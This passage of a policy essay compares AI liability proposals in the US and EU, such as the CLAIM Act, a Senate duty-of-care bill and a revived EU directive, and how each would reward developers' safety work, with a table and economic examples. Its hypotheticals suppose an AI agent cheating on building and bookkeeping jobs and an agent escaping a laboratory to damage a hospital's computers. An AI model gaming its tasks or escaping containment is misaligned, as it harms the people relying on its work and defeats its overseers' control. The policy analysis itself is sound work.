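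Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. A neighbor hit by the falling balcony would be one such third party. The neighbor never saw a model card and had no chance to choose a safer agent, so market pressure offers little protection. But easier lawsuits would lead to deeper safety work only if developers could not defeat them by pointing to an ordinary filter.

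Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would set a duty of care for the most advanced models, but they had not published a text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

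A duty to design with a goal in mind is broad enough to include research into training. But a developer could try to prove that it pursued the goal by producing risk assessments and meeting notes. Klobuchar wants government experts to help verify and test models, which would make it harder to rely on such documents. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it also overrode state liability law, developers could lose an incentive that the new duty might not replace, unless injured people could sue over a breach.

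### Reviving the European proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people to obtain evidence and prove causation when they sued over careless conduct involving AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring it back.

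Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The debate changed nothing by itself, because Parliament can ask for a new law but only the Commission can formally propose one.

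The phone charger comparison overstates the gap, because the revised Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product. Kokalari's reply also has a weakness, since the AI Act regulates companies but does not compensate the people they injure, and many of its duties don't apply yet.

Van Sparrentak's more specific proposal, a liability act covering testing and development, would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive. The directive would not apply if an agent escaped from a laboratory and damaged a hospital's computers before anyone had put it on the market. Liability at that stage could encourage developers to understand an agent before giving it access to the internet. It could also lead them only to buy better containment, which would still be useful.

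### What each proposal would reward

The last column of the table is a judgment about likely effects. Where a proposal has no settled text, the entry is based on the proposal's reported aims.

| Proposal | Stage | Evidence that would matter most | Safety work it would probably reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | In committee in mid-2026 | Documents | Disclosure of known failures |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 | Documents, and no sign of recklessness | Safety frameworks and reports |
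| AI LEAD Act | Referred to committee in 2025 | Feasible alternatives; the product's condition under strict liability | Available filters and controls; perhaps deep work under strict liability |
| Model product liability bill | Template for states | Tests, usable controls and complete records | Red-teaming, monitoring and better controls |
| Model catastrophe bill | Template for states | Outcomes | Anything that prevents a catastrophe, including deep work |
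| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced in 2026 | What the developer knew and ignored | Responses to known dangers |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Harm to a third party, and whatever defenses remain | Controls on agents; deep work if the defenses are narrow |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Design decisions and government tests | Testing, and possibly research |
| New EU liability act | Request from some members of Parliament | Careless conduct or harm, depending on the rule | Containment and testing |

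### Protection based on measured results

A law could reward depth more directly by protecting developers whose products do well on tests that an independent examiner chooses and keeps secret. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, another federal discussion draft, contains some elements of such a law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office lists definitions of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and of independent organizations that would verify developers' work.

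The choice of tests would determine which work the law rewarded. Suppose one developer locks the load file, and its agent never cheats in 1,000 building jobs. In 1,000 bookkeeping jobs, where nobody added a lock, the agent cheats 80 times. Another developer finds a better training method, and its agent cheats four times in each set. Testing only building jobs would reward the lock, but testing both kinds would reward the training method, with 8 failures instead of 80.

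The homeowner, however, would have been safer with the locked file, so the law should not protect a developer that ignored a cheap and available fix. Good results on unfamiliar tasks could protect the developer from the claim that it should have solved the general problem, but the homeowner could still sue over the missing lock.

The required score also affects developers' incentive to fund research. In the economic model, research was worth funding when the court excused only harm of 12 or less. If the limit were 60, the harm that remains with the filter, the filter alone would meet it and research would save the developer nothing. No developer could meet a limit of 5, so all would face full strict liability, under which research is still worth funding. A limit that is too strict therefore discourages research less than one that is too loose.

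That conclusion holds only if developers that miss the limit face strict liability. If a developer can already avoid liability under ordinary negligence law by using a filter, the developer has no reason to seek further protection, however well a legislature designs the tests.

Tests have an advantage over waiting for lawsuits because they can count harms nobody would sue over. They are less useful for very rare disasters, because ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three million jobs without a failure. That may be practical for short questions but not for jobs that take a day.

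### Credit for published research

Rewarding measured results encourages a developer to make its own product safer but gives it little reason to do research that mostly helps its rivals. In the economic model, such a project loses the developer 6 even under full strict liability, because it costs 30 and saves only 24 in damages. A credit worth slightly more than 20% of the project's cost, conditional on publishing the findings, would make the project worthwhile for the developer.

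If courts subtracted the credit from damages, the homeowner would in effect pay for the research. The credit would also be worthless to a developer that owed no damages. Public money, such as the subsidies and prizes Weil suggests, would avoid both problems.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research. A developer could relabel work that makes its models more capable as safety research, or publish many minor papers. The decision would be easier if the prize were paid only after an independent laboratory had reproduced the finding on another company's model. If the project had a one-half chance of success, the prize would have to exceed 12 to cover the expected loss of 6. A small laboratory might not be able to wait for the money, and useful failures would earn nothing.

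Publication would also give the homeowner evidence that the developer knew about the danger. Unless legislators made the paper inadmissible, a developer might reasonably keep its findings private and forgo the credit.
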